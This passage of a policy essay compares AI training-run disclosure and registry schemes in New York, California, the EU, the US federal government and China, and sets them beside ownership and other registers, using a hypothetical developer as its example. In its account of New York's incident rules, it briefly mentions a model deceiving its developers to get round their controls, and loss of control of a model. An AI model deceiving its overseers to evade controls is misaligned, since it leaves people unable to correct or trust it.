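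Readers also could not confirm it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be spending the time on post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another, Jacob Young, replied that if the company used the delay as cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably report it. Outsiders have no direct way to see when Anthropic's chips start on a new model, but a public date gives its employees a clear statement to compare with what they see at work. The outside evaluators who, Amodei wrote, have begun working inside the company can make the same comparison.

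Elon Musk had already gone further in one respect, by disclosing a model's size. IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he told a user on X that the next model from his company xAI, Grok 4.6, would have 2 trillion parameters and should finish its initial training the following week. He disclosed this during the run, whereas the other developer published a start date in advance. Nobody could work out Grok 4.6's compute from his reply, because he gave no token count.

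The two voluntary announcements make it hard to claim that a date or a parameter count is always too sensitive to publish. But they don't show that every developer could safely publish the same facts about every run. Amodei was announcing a delay that made Anthropic look careful, and Musk was promoting a model that he guessed might beat Kimi 3, a rival from the Chinese company Moonshot. Companies have less reason to announce a run that starts on time and looks ordinary.

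### What each objection covers

Opponents of publication worry mainly that it gives away trade secrets, helps attackers, speeds up the race between developers, or alarms people without informing them. The strength of each objection depends on which fact is being published. The ratings below are a rough judgement.

| Fact | Trade secrets | Help to attackers | Faster racing | Alarm without information |
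|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's name | Weak, except for a secret newcomer | Weak | Weak, except for a secret newcomer | Weak |
| Start and end dates | Moderate | Moderate if the site is known | Strong | Weak |
| Compute | Moderate | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Location | Moderate | Strong | Weak | Moderate, mostly for neighbours |
| Test results | Strong for the details | Strong for dangerous abilities | Strong | Strong without an explanation |

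### Trade secrets

Belfield finds a commercial worry about most of the facts that a developer could share before training. A rival could use the dates to guess when Marlpit will release its model, and the compute to estimate the model's performance and Marlpit's costs. Sharing Marlpit's name raises little worry, because everyone in the industry already knows that it trains large models.

Withholding one field may not keep it secret. Marlpit's chips draw about 22 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. A rival that knows the site can estimate its power supply, and from that the number of chips. If it also knows the dates, it can calculate the compute to within a factor of about two, so publishing the site and dates while withholding the compute would protect very little.

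Hadfield and colleagues answer this objection by proposing to keep the registry confidential, and McKernon and colleagues likewise want a registry to be "pragmatically confidential and secure". Confidentiality answers the objection to letting officials see the registry, but mostly concedes the objection to letting the public see it. Hadfield and colleagues do, however, allow for publishing whatever isn't a trade secret.

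Belfield has a better answer, based on the companies' own promises. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised public transparency about how they assess and manage risk, except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". On that wording, a company that withholds a commercially sensitive fact has to show that the harm from disclosing it outweighs the public's gain. Belfield says someone has to make that comparison, but doesn't say how it turns out for dates or compute, which is the hardest part. Belfield also notes an allegation that some companies keep quiet about training data because disclosure could help copyright holders sue them. If that is true, their motive has nothing to do with protecting innovation.

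METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much a company may share voluntarily. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR had access to measurements of pre-training and reinforcement learning, compute figures, scores of internal models and interviews with staff. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it did so to keep the bulk of the most informative evidence from rivals. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

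So even a company that redacted heavily didn't need to hide the conclusion. It is harder to say whether it needed to hide so much of the evidence. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the answer, and only people who have seen the redacted passages can judge. METR's table is a sensible compromise, since readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. A registry could do the same by marking a field "withheld" and giving the reason, so that nobody thinks the field was left blank.

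The dispute reached the British parliament when Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. The company's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne replied the same day, recognising the case against publication and asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (White, 2026; Byrne, 2026; both in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). His request was reasonable, because the fear that rivals will read the evidence is a reason not to publish it, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that can keep it confidential. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to go further and subpoena the company.

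### Help to attackers and saboteurs

A spy who wants to steal Marl-1 would like to know where it is and when it will be worth stealing. The weights are nearly worthless on 2 March and very valuable by the end of May. Location is therefore the most sensitive of the basic facts, and dates become more sensitive once the location is known. The objection hardly applies to the developer's name, and a compute figure alone won't help anyone get into the building where the weights are kept.

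Belfield replies that the location is increasingly obvious anyway, because the largest clusters need so much power that anyone with satellite images can spot the gas turbines or the line to a nearby power station. Belfield adds that a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for frontier training, so finding the cluster would mean finding the run. The point about satellites is convincing, but the second is less so, because companies also use big clusters for experiments and for serving customers. An attacker who already knows where Marlpit's data centre is may still not know which weeks matter, and could learn this from the registry.

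Security arrangements and some test results are riskier to publish. A description of how Marlpit protects its weights would help an attacker get past those protections. Belfield would have the company state publicly only whether its security meets its commitments, and give the government the details and its level on a five-step scale from the research organisation RAND. Detailed results from tests of biological or hacking ability could also help someone misuse the model. But before training, Marlpit could publish only a forecast. A forecast that the model may be good at finding software flaws is far more useful to the hospital than to the attacker, who can't use Marl-1 yet.

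### Faster racing between developers

If a rival of Marlpit's reads on 1 March that a large run will finish at the end of May, it might shorten its own safety tests to release in July. Belfield takes this risk seriously. The worry is strongest for dates, compute and expected abilities, which a competitor would want to match, and weakest for facts no rival would race over, such as the developer's address or the weeks set aside for outside testing.

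Secrecy can cause racing too. A nervous company that doesn't know how far along its rivals are will probably guess high. A rival that knew Anthropic wouldn't begin pretraining before January had less reason to rush in December than one that feared it had begun in November. But it also had six weeks to catch up. Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nobody knows yet whether the reassurance or the chance to catch up had the larger effect, and the answer may differ from one rival to the next.

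Publishing can also push companies to copy each other's good habits. Amodei says that when new employees tell Anthropic they came because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take an interest in the practice. He is not a neutral witness, but the mechanism is plausible, and it depends on people outside the company knowing about the practice. Belfield hopes for a similar effect on security standards and clean energy. These arguments don't justify publishing parameter counts. Developers tend to boast about technical figures, as Musk did in his remark about beating Kimi 3, although a plain registry entry would not include the boast.

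### Alarm without information

Most people can't interpret a compute figure such as 1.2 × 10^26. They may take it as a sign of danger because it is enormous, or ignore it for the same reason. This objection applies most to compute figures, then to raw test scores. A name and a date are easy to understand, but neighbours who learn the location might worry about an AI disaster, although noise from the cooling fans is more likely to affect them.

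The METR report shows that experts can have the same trouble. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz gives the plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, which runs from a modest change to an extraordinary one. He read the findings as grim and thought METR was hinting that the redacted evidence made a stronger case. That may be right, although METR found much of the redacted evidence ambiguous. Readers had a serious verdict but could not work out how worried to be.

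Yet the published part did inform people. Mowshowitz points out that anyone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump. The public report includes the scores of internal models, which made that argument much harder to defend. According to Mowshowitz, many readers revised their forecasts. Some may have become more alarmed, which is reasonable if the pace really has doubled.

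For a training run, the remedy is mostly to explain the number in writing. Marlpit could put a few plain sentences beside it, saying that the model will probably be somewhat better than its last one at programming, that an outside laboratory will test it in June, and that anyone with concerns can write to a named person. Some readers would still be frightened. Others would suspect Marlpit of playing down the risk, with some reason, because the company wrote the explanation itself.

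## How AI laws divide the record between officials and the public

None of the AI laws in New York, California, the European Union or China gives the public a list of training runs. Depending on the law, the record covers a company, a model, a product or a set of documents, and the part the public can see also varies. The US government came closest to a register of runs with a reporting requirement that lasted from October 2023 to January 2025, but the public saw none of the reports.

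### New York's list of companies

Large AI developers can already register in New York, although they don't have to until 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports, citing the state's Department of Financial Services, that the department's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) opened the registration portal on 10 November. A week later the attorney general announced a separate unit to pursue violations.

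The form required by Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026) is short. A company must give its name and every name it trades under, the addresses of its headquarters and its New York offices, its owners, and three contacts for officials. A private company must list everyone who holds 5% or more of it or has done so in the past five years. If the company or its ultimate parent is listed on a stock market, it must list only holders of 50% or more, which will often mean just a parent company.

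DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details. The statute doesn't make clear whether the list should also include addresses and owners. The explicit ban on publishing contact details suggests that legislators expected the list to include more of the form than company names, since a list of names alone would have no contact details to leave out. DIGIT could reasonably decide either way.

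The list will show developers but not their training runs, because the form covers no information about models, compute or dates. Marlpit must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a model changes owner. It could train five models between renewals without changing its entry.

Some developers will also be absent from the list. The law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. If Marlpit trains Marl-1 in Texas with engineers in California, and has nothing else on sale, it may not have to file until New Yorkers can use the model in September. Most big developers already have customers in the state, so this matters mainly for newcomers. The $500 million revenue test, based on the previous calendar year, matters more. A laboratory with several billion dollars from investors and no product could train a model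 far above 10^26 operations and stay off the list.

The fine for not filing is small compared with the $135 million for Marlpit's chips. DIGIT can charge $1,000 a day after a hearing, so Marlpit would owe $90,000 if it stayed unregistered for the ninety days of its run. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, counts a missing disclosure statement among the violations that can bring these penalties.

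DIGIT could make the list more useful without a new law. It prescribes the form, and under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) it may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The section's examples are information after an incident, plans and protocols, and copies of companies' safety frameworks. These examples don't limit DIGIT's power, but requiring start dates for training runs would go much further, and a developer might well challenge that in court.

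### What New York publishes and what it keeps confidential

In the act's opening findings, the New York State Legislature wrote that standard disclosures are necessary to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. The next finding, about safety incidents, mentions only reports to the government. The rest of the act follows this division quite closely.

Most of the information available to the public will be on companies' own websites. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), section 1421, requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from using its models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within thirty days. A developer that deploys a new frontier model must publish a transparency report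 giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and explain to what extent outside evaluators took part.

"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, other than an outside evaluator. Marlpit's staff can therefore use Marl-1 from June, and an outside laboratory can test it, before any report is due. Marlpit publishes the report by 1 September, when it releases the model. The report doesn't have to mention training compute or when the run began. If Marlpit keeps a model for its own staff, no report is due.

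Officials initially see roughly the same version of these documents as the public. Section 1421 requires companies to publish them but not to send the office an unredacted copy. A developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could presumably ask for that version later, but nobody in government has to check the redactions when the document is published.

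Officials learn more from the confidential reports. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), section 1422, requires large developers to send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The office may pass reports and summaries to other governmental bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using an existing financial-regulation platform to share them with other states.

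For Marl-1's three months of internal use, the office might receive a summary of the risks, while the public would have only Marlpit's general framework. Even the office might receive nothing about this model, because Marlpit has to summarise only the assessments it makes, and its own framework partly determines which ones it makes.

The definition of an incident is narrow too. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law reserves that term for events that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do over a billion dollars of damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't occur in a test meant to provoke it. Even if the law had applied to the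 model, OpenAI's lawyers might well have argued that July's break-in at Hugging Face met none of these conditions.

Section 1422 exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from New York's public-records law. The exemption for the assessments refers to assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send summaries of them is in section 1422. This looks like a mistake made in copying California's law, which puts that duty in its section on published documents. A court would probably still protect the summaries, especially since section 1422 also requires the office to restrict access to them.

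The exemption does not mention disclosure statements. A reporter could therefore request Marlpit's registration form, and to refuse, DIGIT would need one of the public-records law's ordinary grounds, such as privacy or harm to a company's competitive position. Privacy would probably cover the contacts' phone numbers, but withholding an office address would be much harder to justify. The owners' identities are the information most worth contesting, because the public often doesn't know who a private company's shareholders are, and some shareholders would prefer to stay unknown.

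From 2028 the office must also write a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. The report goes to the governor and legislative leaders, and the section does not require publication, although reports like this usually become public. Anonymity will be difficult with so few developers. If the registry lists eight developers and one incident happened that year, readers will probably guess whose it was, unless the office removes so much detail that they can't learn anything from the report.

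### California has the documents but no list

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same thresholds as New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. Marlpit can publish one set of documents for both states.

California's confidential records are also similar to New York's. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and quarterly summaries of internal-use assessments, both of which are exempt from California's public-records law. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, while New York gives them 72 hours. The office must produce its first anonymised yearly report in 2027, a year before New York's.

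SB 53 has no registration form, so companies don't have to tell the state that the law covers them. A Californian who wants to know which companies are frontier developers must know where to look and search for published frameworks one company at a time. New York's list adds very few facts about AI, but it gives DIGIT a set of companies to check on. If a registered company sends no quarterly summary, DIGIT can see that it hasn't sent one and ask why. In California, officials would first have to work out that the company should have sent one.

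Illinois has moved slightly closer to the training stage. Its AI safety law names development as one of its triggers, according to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis of unreleased models. The analysis adds that US state laws still attach the main disclosure duties to deployment and reach training indirectly, through assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits.

### The EU's duty to publish a list of models

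The European Union's AI Act can require a provider to report a model before it reaches the threshold of 10^25 operations. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from the day the model reaches the threshold or the day the provider learns that it will. Marlpit's two weeks began when it settled its plan for Marl-1, probably in February or earlier, because the plan showed that the model would pass the threshold. At a steady pace, Marl-1 does so on 8 March, and counting from that day would make the notification due around 22 March.

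The notification only has to contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. The Commission can demand technical documents and access to the model later. Marlpit still has to notify if it thinks Marl-1 is an exception that poses no systemic risk. It can make that argument in the notification, and the Commission may reject it. This is sensible, because otherwise a company could stay silent whenever it thought it deserved an exemption.

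The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, or one below the compute threshold, based on criteria that include its abilities and number of users. Marlpit's distilled model, at 1.2 × 10^24 operations, does not trigger automatic notification, but designation could bring it under the same rules. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Officials have to learn about such a model first, so designation works better for a popular product than for an obscure one.

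Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. If officials added Marl-1 as soon as they heard of it, Europeans could read its name six months before its release. But the article sets no deadline for adding a model and doesn't specify what the list must include besides the models.

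It isn't clear whether the list is public yet. By early December 2026, sixteen months after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, the Commission's pages on the AI Act showed no obvious sign of it. The Commission does publish lists that companies want to be on. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced the names of more than 180 organisations that had signed its code on labelling AI-generated content.

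Officials almost certainly have their own working list of models with systemic risk. On 24 August the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. To send those, the office needed some view of which models belonged in the category. Huxiu notes, however, that the Commission did not publish the full list of recipients when it confirmed the requests, which went to more than thirty companies.

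The Commission was equally reticent in September. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a press briefing at which the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission then declined to say which model versions were available in the EU. There may be good legal reasons for this caution, but model versions on sale are hardly secret, and outsiders can't tell whether officials were protecting the information or didn't have it.

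In at least one case, officials did not have the information before the public did. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports the complaint and lists the AI Office's new channels: a tool for public complaints, another for companies that build on the models, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. Officials may learn through these channels about problems that no notification would include.

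### Europe's unreleased models and trade secrets

A gap in the act's definitions may explain part of the EU's trouble with unreleased models. The definition of a general-purpose AI model, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. Huxiu argues that together these definitions leave unclear whether the duties apply to a model like OpenAI's, which was still in internal testing.

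Under a broad reading of the act, a model counts from the start of its large pre-training run, as the Commission's guidelines say, so Marlpit must notify in February. Under a narrow reading, Marl-1 is a research project until September. The broad reading fits Article 52 better, since a duty to notify when a company knows its model will cross the threshold would make little sense if nothing counted before release. But that argument is strongest for a model the company plans to offer to customers. If Marlpit intends never to sell Marl-1, a lawyer could reasonably argue that there is no provider and nothing to notify.

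For models that companies do notify, *Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) limits what officials can pass on. Everyone who applies the act must respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, especially intellectual property, trade secrets and source code. The European Commission's *Recital 167* gives the reasons, which also include public and national security and the integrity of legal proceedings, and describes confidentiality as a condition of trust between the authorities involved.

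Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the article for favouring companies. Regulators have to show that disclosure is "strictly necessary", a phrase the act doesn't define, while a company can often block access merely by asserting that something is confidential. This objection is serious for technical documents, where officials may not know enough to challenge the claim. It is less persuasive for the list of models, because Article 52 requires that list and Marl-1's name can't be a trade secret once the model is on sale. Marlpit would have more reason to object before release, particularly if the name or timing would reveal a product that rivals didn't expect.

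### An EU database with a closed section

The EU has a separate database for "high-risk" AI systems, meaning products for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and policing. Its access rules are more detailed than those for large models, though it has nothing to do with training compute. Under the act, the database is meant to help officials with their work and make AI more transparent to the public. The European Commission's *Article 71* makes it public by default, easy to search and machine-readable.

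Police, migration, asylum and border-control systems go into a secure section of the EU database. Only the European Commission and certain national authorities can see these entries, according to the Commission's *Article 49* and its *Frequently Asked Questions* on a trial site for the database. So a resident could look up a system that screens job applicants but not one that assesses asylum claims, even though the second may affect someone's life more.

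Companies submit less information to the closed section of the database than to the public one. A company registering a police system leaves out the description of the data the system uses and how it works, along with the certificate and the declaration that it meets EU rules. Statewatch's *Annex II*, which lists the fields, shows that companies also need not supply instructions for use for police and migration systems. An official who relied on the database alone would know less about a border-control system than the public knows about hiring software, though national authorities can obtain documents in other ways.

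Companies that test high-risk systems in real conditions before release also register the tests. Only the Commission and market surveillance authorities can read those entries, unless the company agrees to publish them. If the same rule applied to training runs, officials could see Marl-1's entry in March, and Marlpit would decide whether anyone else could.

The database also covers companies that claim an exemption. A provider that decides its system is not high-risk, even though it has a use on the sensitive list, must still register the system, so outsiders can question the decision. Under New York's law, there would be no such record of a company's decision that its training run was just below a compute threshold.

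It will be a while before anyone can judge how well this works. Gao reports that the EU has postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Systems that help run electricity, water and other critical infrastructure will go on national registers instead of the EU database.

### Washington's reports on runs and clusters

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report, on a continuing basis, their current and planned training runs above 10^26 operations. The reports also had to cover how companies protected the training from intruders, who held the weights, and the results of safety tests in which people deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. Models trained mainly on biological sequence data had a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations.

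The order also required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster with sufficiently fast networking that could exceed 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that threshold takes about 100,000 H100 chips. Marlpit, with 31,000, would have had to report its training run but not its cluster.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would have covered any large run a company was conducting or planned to begin within six months. The company would then have had thirty days to answer the department's questions. Marlpit's run, due to start on 1 March, would have appeared in its report for the last quarter of the previous year. No scheme now in force would give American officials similar advance notice.

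The public would have received nothing, because neither the order nor the proposal called for a published list. Both relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. When a company asks for confidential treatment under that law, officials may not publish the information unless the president finds that withholding it is against the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully discloses it risks up to a year in prison.

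These terms suited the purpose of the order's reporting requirement, which was to ensure that safe and reliable AI was available for defence and critical infrastructure. An agency can pursue that without telling a school anything. The school's interests were also not part of the legal test for publication. The department could not later have published even a list of names and start dates unless companies chose not to claim confidentiality, the president made a finding about defence, or a different law applied.

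President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department never finalized its proposal. Federal officials have since relied on voluntary arrangements. In an early example from August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

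Testers with early access can learn things about a model that no form would reveal, but they get little warning of a training run and learn only about companies that agree to take part. The companies do not have to publish a list of what they have shown to whom. In 2026, the main plans for mandatory federal filings, including the quarterly reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants, were still proposals.

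### China's two versions of an entry

Companies that file with China's algorithm registry give officials a longer record than the one they draft for the public. Under rules in force since March 2022, companies must register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. They submit their name, the type of service and algorithm, the field of use, an assessment of the algorithm's risks, and the text they propose to make public.

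The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, publishes each filed algorithm's name and type, the company, the product, its main use and a filing number. Only officials see the risk assessment. An outsider can find a product without already knowing its name, but can't check whether the company's public description matches what it told the regulator.

Rules from 2023 extended registration to generative AI services for the Chinese public that have the same potential to influence opinion, and added a security assessment. The regulator also publishes lists of these services, with the model's name, company, region and registration date, but not the training compute or when training began.

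The timing makes sense for a government concerned with what people see and read. The stated aims of the 2022 rules include national security, the public interest and "core socialist values". A company has ten working days after launch to register its algorithm, which would give Marlpit until 15 September rather than 11 September. For a generative service, the security assessment comes earlier. A company has to register even a modest algorithm that selects news stories, but may not have to register an enormous model that it uses only in its own laboratory.

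### The schemes side by side

The federal row describes rules that no longer apply or never took effect. The other rows describe enacted laws, although some of the duties in those laws have not yet begun.

| Scheme | Stated purpose | What goes on record | When it is due | What officials receive | What the public can see | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Timely, accurate information for the government and the public | Large frontier developers | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state; renewal every two years | Identity, addresses, owners, contacts; incident reports; quarterly summaries of internal-use risk | List of developers; frameworks and release reports on company websites | Public-records exemption for incident reports and internal-use assessments; no mention of registration forms |
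| California | Transparency about frontier models and catastrophic risk | No registry; company documents and reports | Release reports at deployment; incidents within 15 days; risk summaries every three months | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | Frameworks and release reports on company websites | Public-records exemption for the confidential reports |
| EU, large models | Identifying and supervising models with systemic risk | Models with systemic risk | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing the model will reach it | Evidence that the model meets the threshold; further documents on request | A list the Commission must publish, with no obvious sign of it by early December 2026 | Article 78, plus protection for trade secrets in the list |
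| EU, high-risk systems | Helping officials and informing the public | AI products for sensitive uses | Before sale or use | Provider, purpose, status and other product details; fewer for police and migration systems | Most entries, but not the closed section or, by default, real-world tests | Access to closed entries only for the Commission and certain national authorities |
| US federal, 2023 order and 2024 proposal | National defence and critical infrastructure | Training runs and large clusters | Continuing reports under the order; quarterly under the proposal, including plans for the next six months | Planned and current training, security, holders of weights, safety tests, cluster locations | Nothing | Defense Production Act confidentiality on request, unless the president finds that withholding harms national defence |
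| China | National security, public interest and control of online content | Algorithms and generative AI services that could influence opinion | Algorithms within ten working days of launch; security assessment for generative services before launch | Provider, service, algorithm type, field of use and risk assessment | Names, products, main uses and filing numbers; shorter entries for generative services | Risk assessments stay with the regulator |

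## What registries in other fields show

Most of the AI laws are too new to show how well they work. Governments have kept registers of company owners, clinical trials, dangerous pathogens and hazardous chemicals for much longer. In that time, filers have missed deadlines, readers have learned things from the records, and a court has intervened in one case. The table compares these registers with a register of training runs, using rough figures.

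| | Who files | How long the activity lasts | Value of an entry to rivals | What outsiders can see anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | A few companies | Weeks or months | High | Large data centres and their power supply, but not what the chips are doing |
| EU company ownership | Millions of companies | Years | Usually low | Almost nothing |
| Clinical trials | Thousands of companies, universities and hospitals | Months or years | Moderate | A fair amount, because doctors and patients take part |
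| US pathogen laboratories | Between two and three hundred laboratories | Years | Low, though high to a thief | The building, but not what is in the freezers |
| US chemical accident plans | About 12,000 sites | Decades | Low to moderate | The plant, its tanks and its deliveries |

### Company ownership: why the EU opened its registers

The beneficial owner of a company is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, however many other companies stand in between. Someone with a stake of at least 25% usually counts as a beneficial owner, according to *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026), a brief from the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU.

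In 2015 an EU directive required member states to keep registers of companies' real owners, to make it harder for money launderers to hide behind shell companies. Police and other authorities could see everything, and banks could check their customers. Everyone else had to show a "legitimate interest", which the directive didn't define. Open Ownership's *Striking a balance* calls these rules ineffective in practice, because investigative journalists and campaign groups either couldn't get access or couldn't do much with it.

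The EU dropped that condition in 2018 and opened the registers to everyone. *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, quotes the legislators' reasons. They argued that the press and campaign groups could examine the information, help investigations and put reputational pressure on owners. They also expected confidence in financial markets to rise, but called this a side effect, not the purpose.

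Outsiders did make discoveries using public registers. In 2018, Transparency International's Czech chapter used Slovakia's to show that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company. Luxembourg set up its register in 2019, and the next year, for the first time in the country's history, more companies closed there than opened. Owners with something to hide may have been leaving, but the pandemic also disrupted business everywhere that year.

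### The ruling against general public access

Two cases from Luxembourg ended the open registers. Zigo (2023), in *CJEU*, describes the first claimant, an executive known as WM, who owned a property company and often travelled to unstable, high-crime countries. WM feared kidnapping and blackmail and asked the register to hide the entry. The second claimant, a company called Sovim, objected on principle that publication infringed its owner's privacy. The register refused both requests, and a Luxembourg court asked the Court of Justice whether public access was lawful.

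In November 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the rule that opened registers of company owners to the general public. According to the Court's digest of the case, a public entry lets anyone build a profile of the owner's wealth and investments, including people with no interest in preventing money laundering. Once others have copied the information, the owner can do very little about it. The Court therefore found that public access seriously interfered with the rights to private life and to the protection of personal data.

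The Court accepted that preventing money laundering was important enough to justify even a serious interference. The Council of the EU had also relied on the principle of transparency, but the Court, as Zigo explains, held that this principle mainly concerns public bodies and couldn't by itself justify exposing private people.

Public access met the next test because it could help to prevent money laundering, but the Court found that it was not necessary. The press, campaign groups working on money laundering and people about to do business with a company all had a legitimate interest, so a law could give them access without giving it to everyone. The European Commission had argued that "legitimate interest" was hard to define, but the Court replied that this did not justify giving access to the whole public.

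The rule was also disproportionate. Authorities and banks have the main responsibility for fighting money laundering, and the Court found no extra benefit large enough to offset the extra intrusion. The directive was vague too, because it let the public see "at least" certain facts and set no upper limit. States could require readers to register online and could exempt owners in danger, but *Anti-money-laundering directive* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022) explains that these optional safeguards were not enough.

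Advocate General Pitruzzella, who advised the Court on the case, had proposed a milder outcome. He thought publishing the basic fields was only moderately intrusive, and he would have kept them public but stopped states from adding more. He also wanted the bodies running the registers to know who was reading them and to tell the owner if necessary.

### Access after the ruling

The Court's argument on necessity depends on the narrower kind of access working, and that kind of access had already failed once. At least eight countries suspended public access immediately after the ruling. Transparency International EU complains that this shut out the journalists and campaigners whose interest the Court had just recognised.

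The group's parent organisation later applied for access in fourteen countries that had legitimate-interest rules. Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* reports that Sweden granted access at once and Belgium did so in less than a week. Ireland refused the same day, because the request didn't link the company to a convicted person or to assets in a high-risk country. Hungary refused after four months, and Germany had still not answered a request from March 2025. Finland charged €200 for general access, and Lithuania required applicants to answer more than twenty questions. An anti-corruption group is about the easiest applicant to approve, so a freelance journalist would probably have had more difficulty getting access.

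Most of the fourteen countries also granted access one company at a time. A journalist who already suspected a company could ask about it, but couldn't browse the register to find others. This is close to a lookup that only people approved by an official may use.

The EU tried to fix this in a new directive. The European Union's *Specific access rules to beneficial ownership registers for persons with legitimate interest* (2024) presumes that journalists, campaign groups and academics who work on money laundering have a legitimate interest. They can see an owner's name, month and year of birth, country of residence, nationality and stake, and can look up past owners. The register records who reads it, and owners may ask to see that record, but if the reader was a journalist or a campaign group, the owner learns only the reader's occupation. Officials have separate access, which the European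 Union's *General rules regarding access to beneficial ownership registers by competent authorities* (2024) describes as "immediate, unfiltered, direct and free".

Member states had until 10 July 2026 to put the detailed access rules into national law. In September the Commission sent formal letters to eighteen that hadn't reported doing so in full, giving them two months to reply. *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) found that only Austria had brought new access rules into operation by then, and found no new step in eleven of the countries. Some of the eighteen, including France and Luxembourg, already had a form of legitimate-interest access, but four years after the ruling the replacement for public access is still patchy.

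The Court of Justice of the European Union has also applied its reasoning to a shareholder register. Latvia had put the details of all shareholders in public limited companies online, where anyone could download them in bulk without giving their name. After seventeen minority shareholders complained, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026) held that EU law prohibits this, and again named legitimate-interest access as the less intrusive option. Latvia aimed partly to protect people who do business with a company, but the Court did not see how a list of small shareholders would help them.

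Both rulings protect people's private lives, whereas most facts about a training run concern a company. The rulings would probably not stop a European registry from publishing that Marlpit began a run on 1 March, but they could make it harder to publish the personal details in an entry. New York seeks the names of everyone who holds 5% or more of a private developer, and a European registry that put such a list online would have to explain why the whole public needed it.

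The Court's question about whether a smaller group of readers would be enough is also useful for AI, although the answer may differ. Officials can describe in advance most of the people who use ownership data to fight money laundering. But the people who might need notice of a training run include teachers, hospital staff and employers, and a rule that admitted all of them would exclude hardly anyone. Delay also matters more for AI, because an ownership record is usually still useful after four months, while Marlpit's run would have finished by then.

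### Clinical trials: notice at the start

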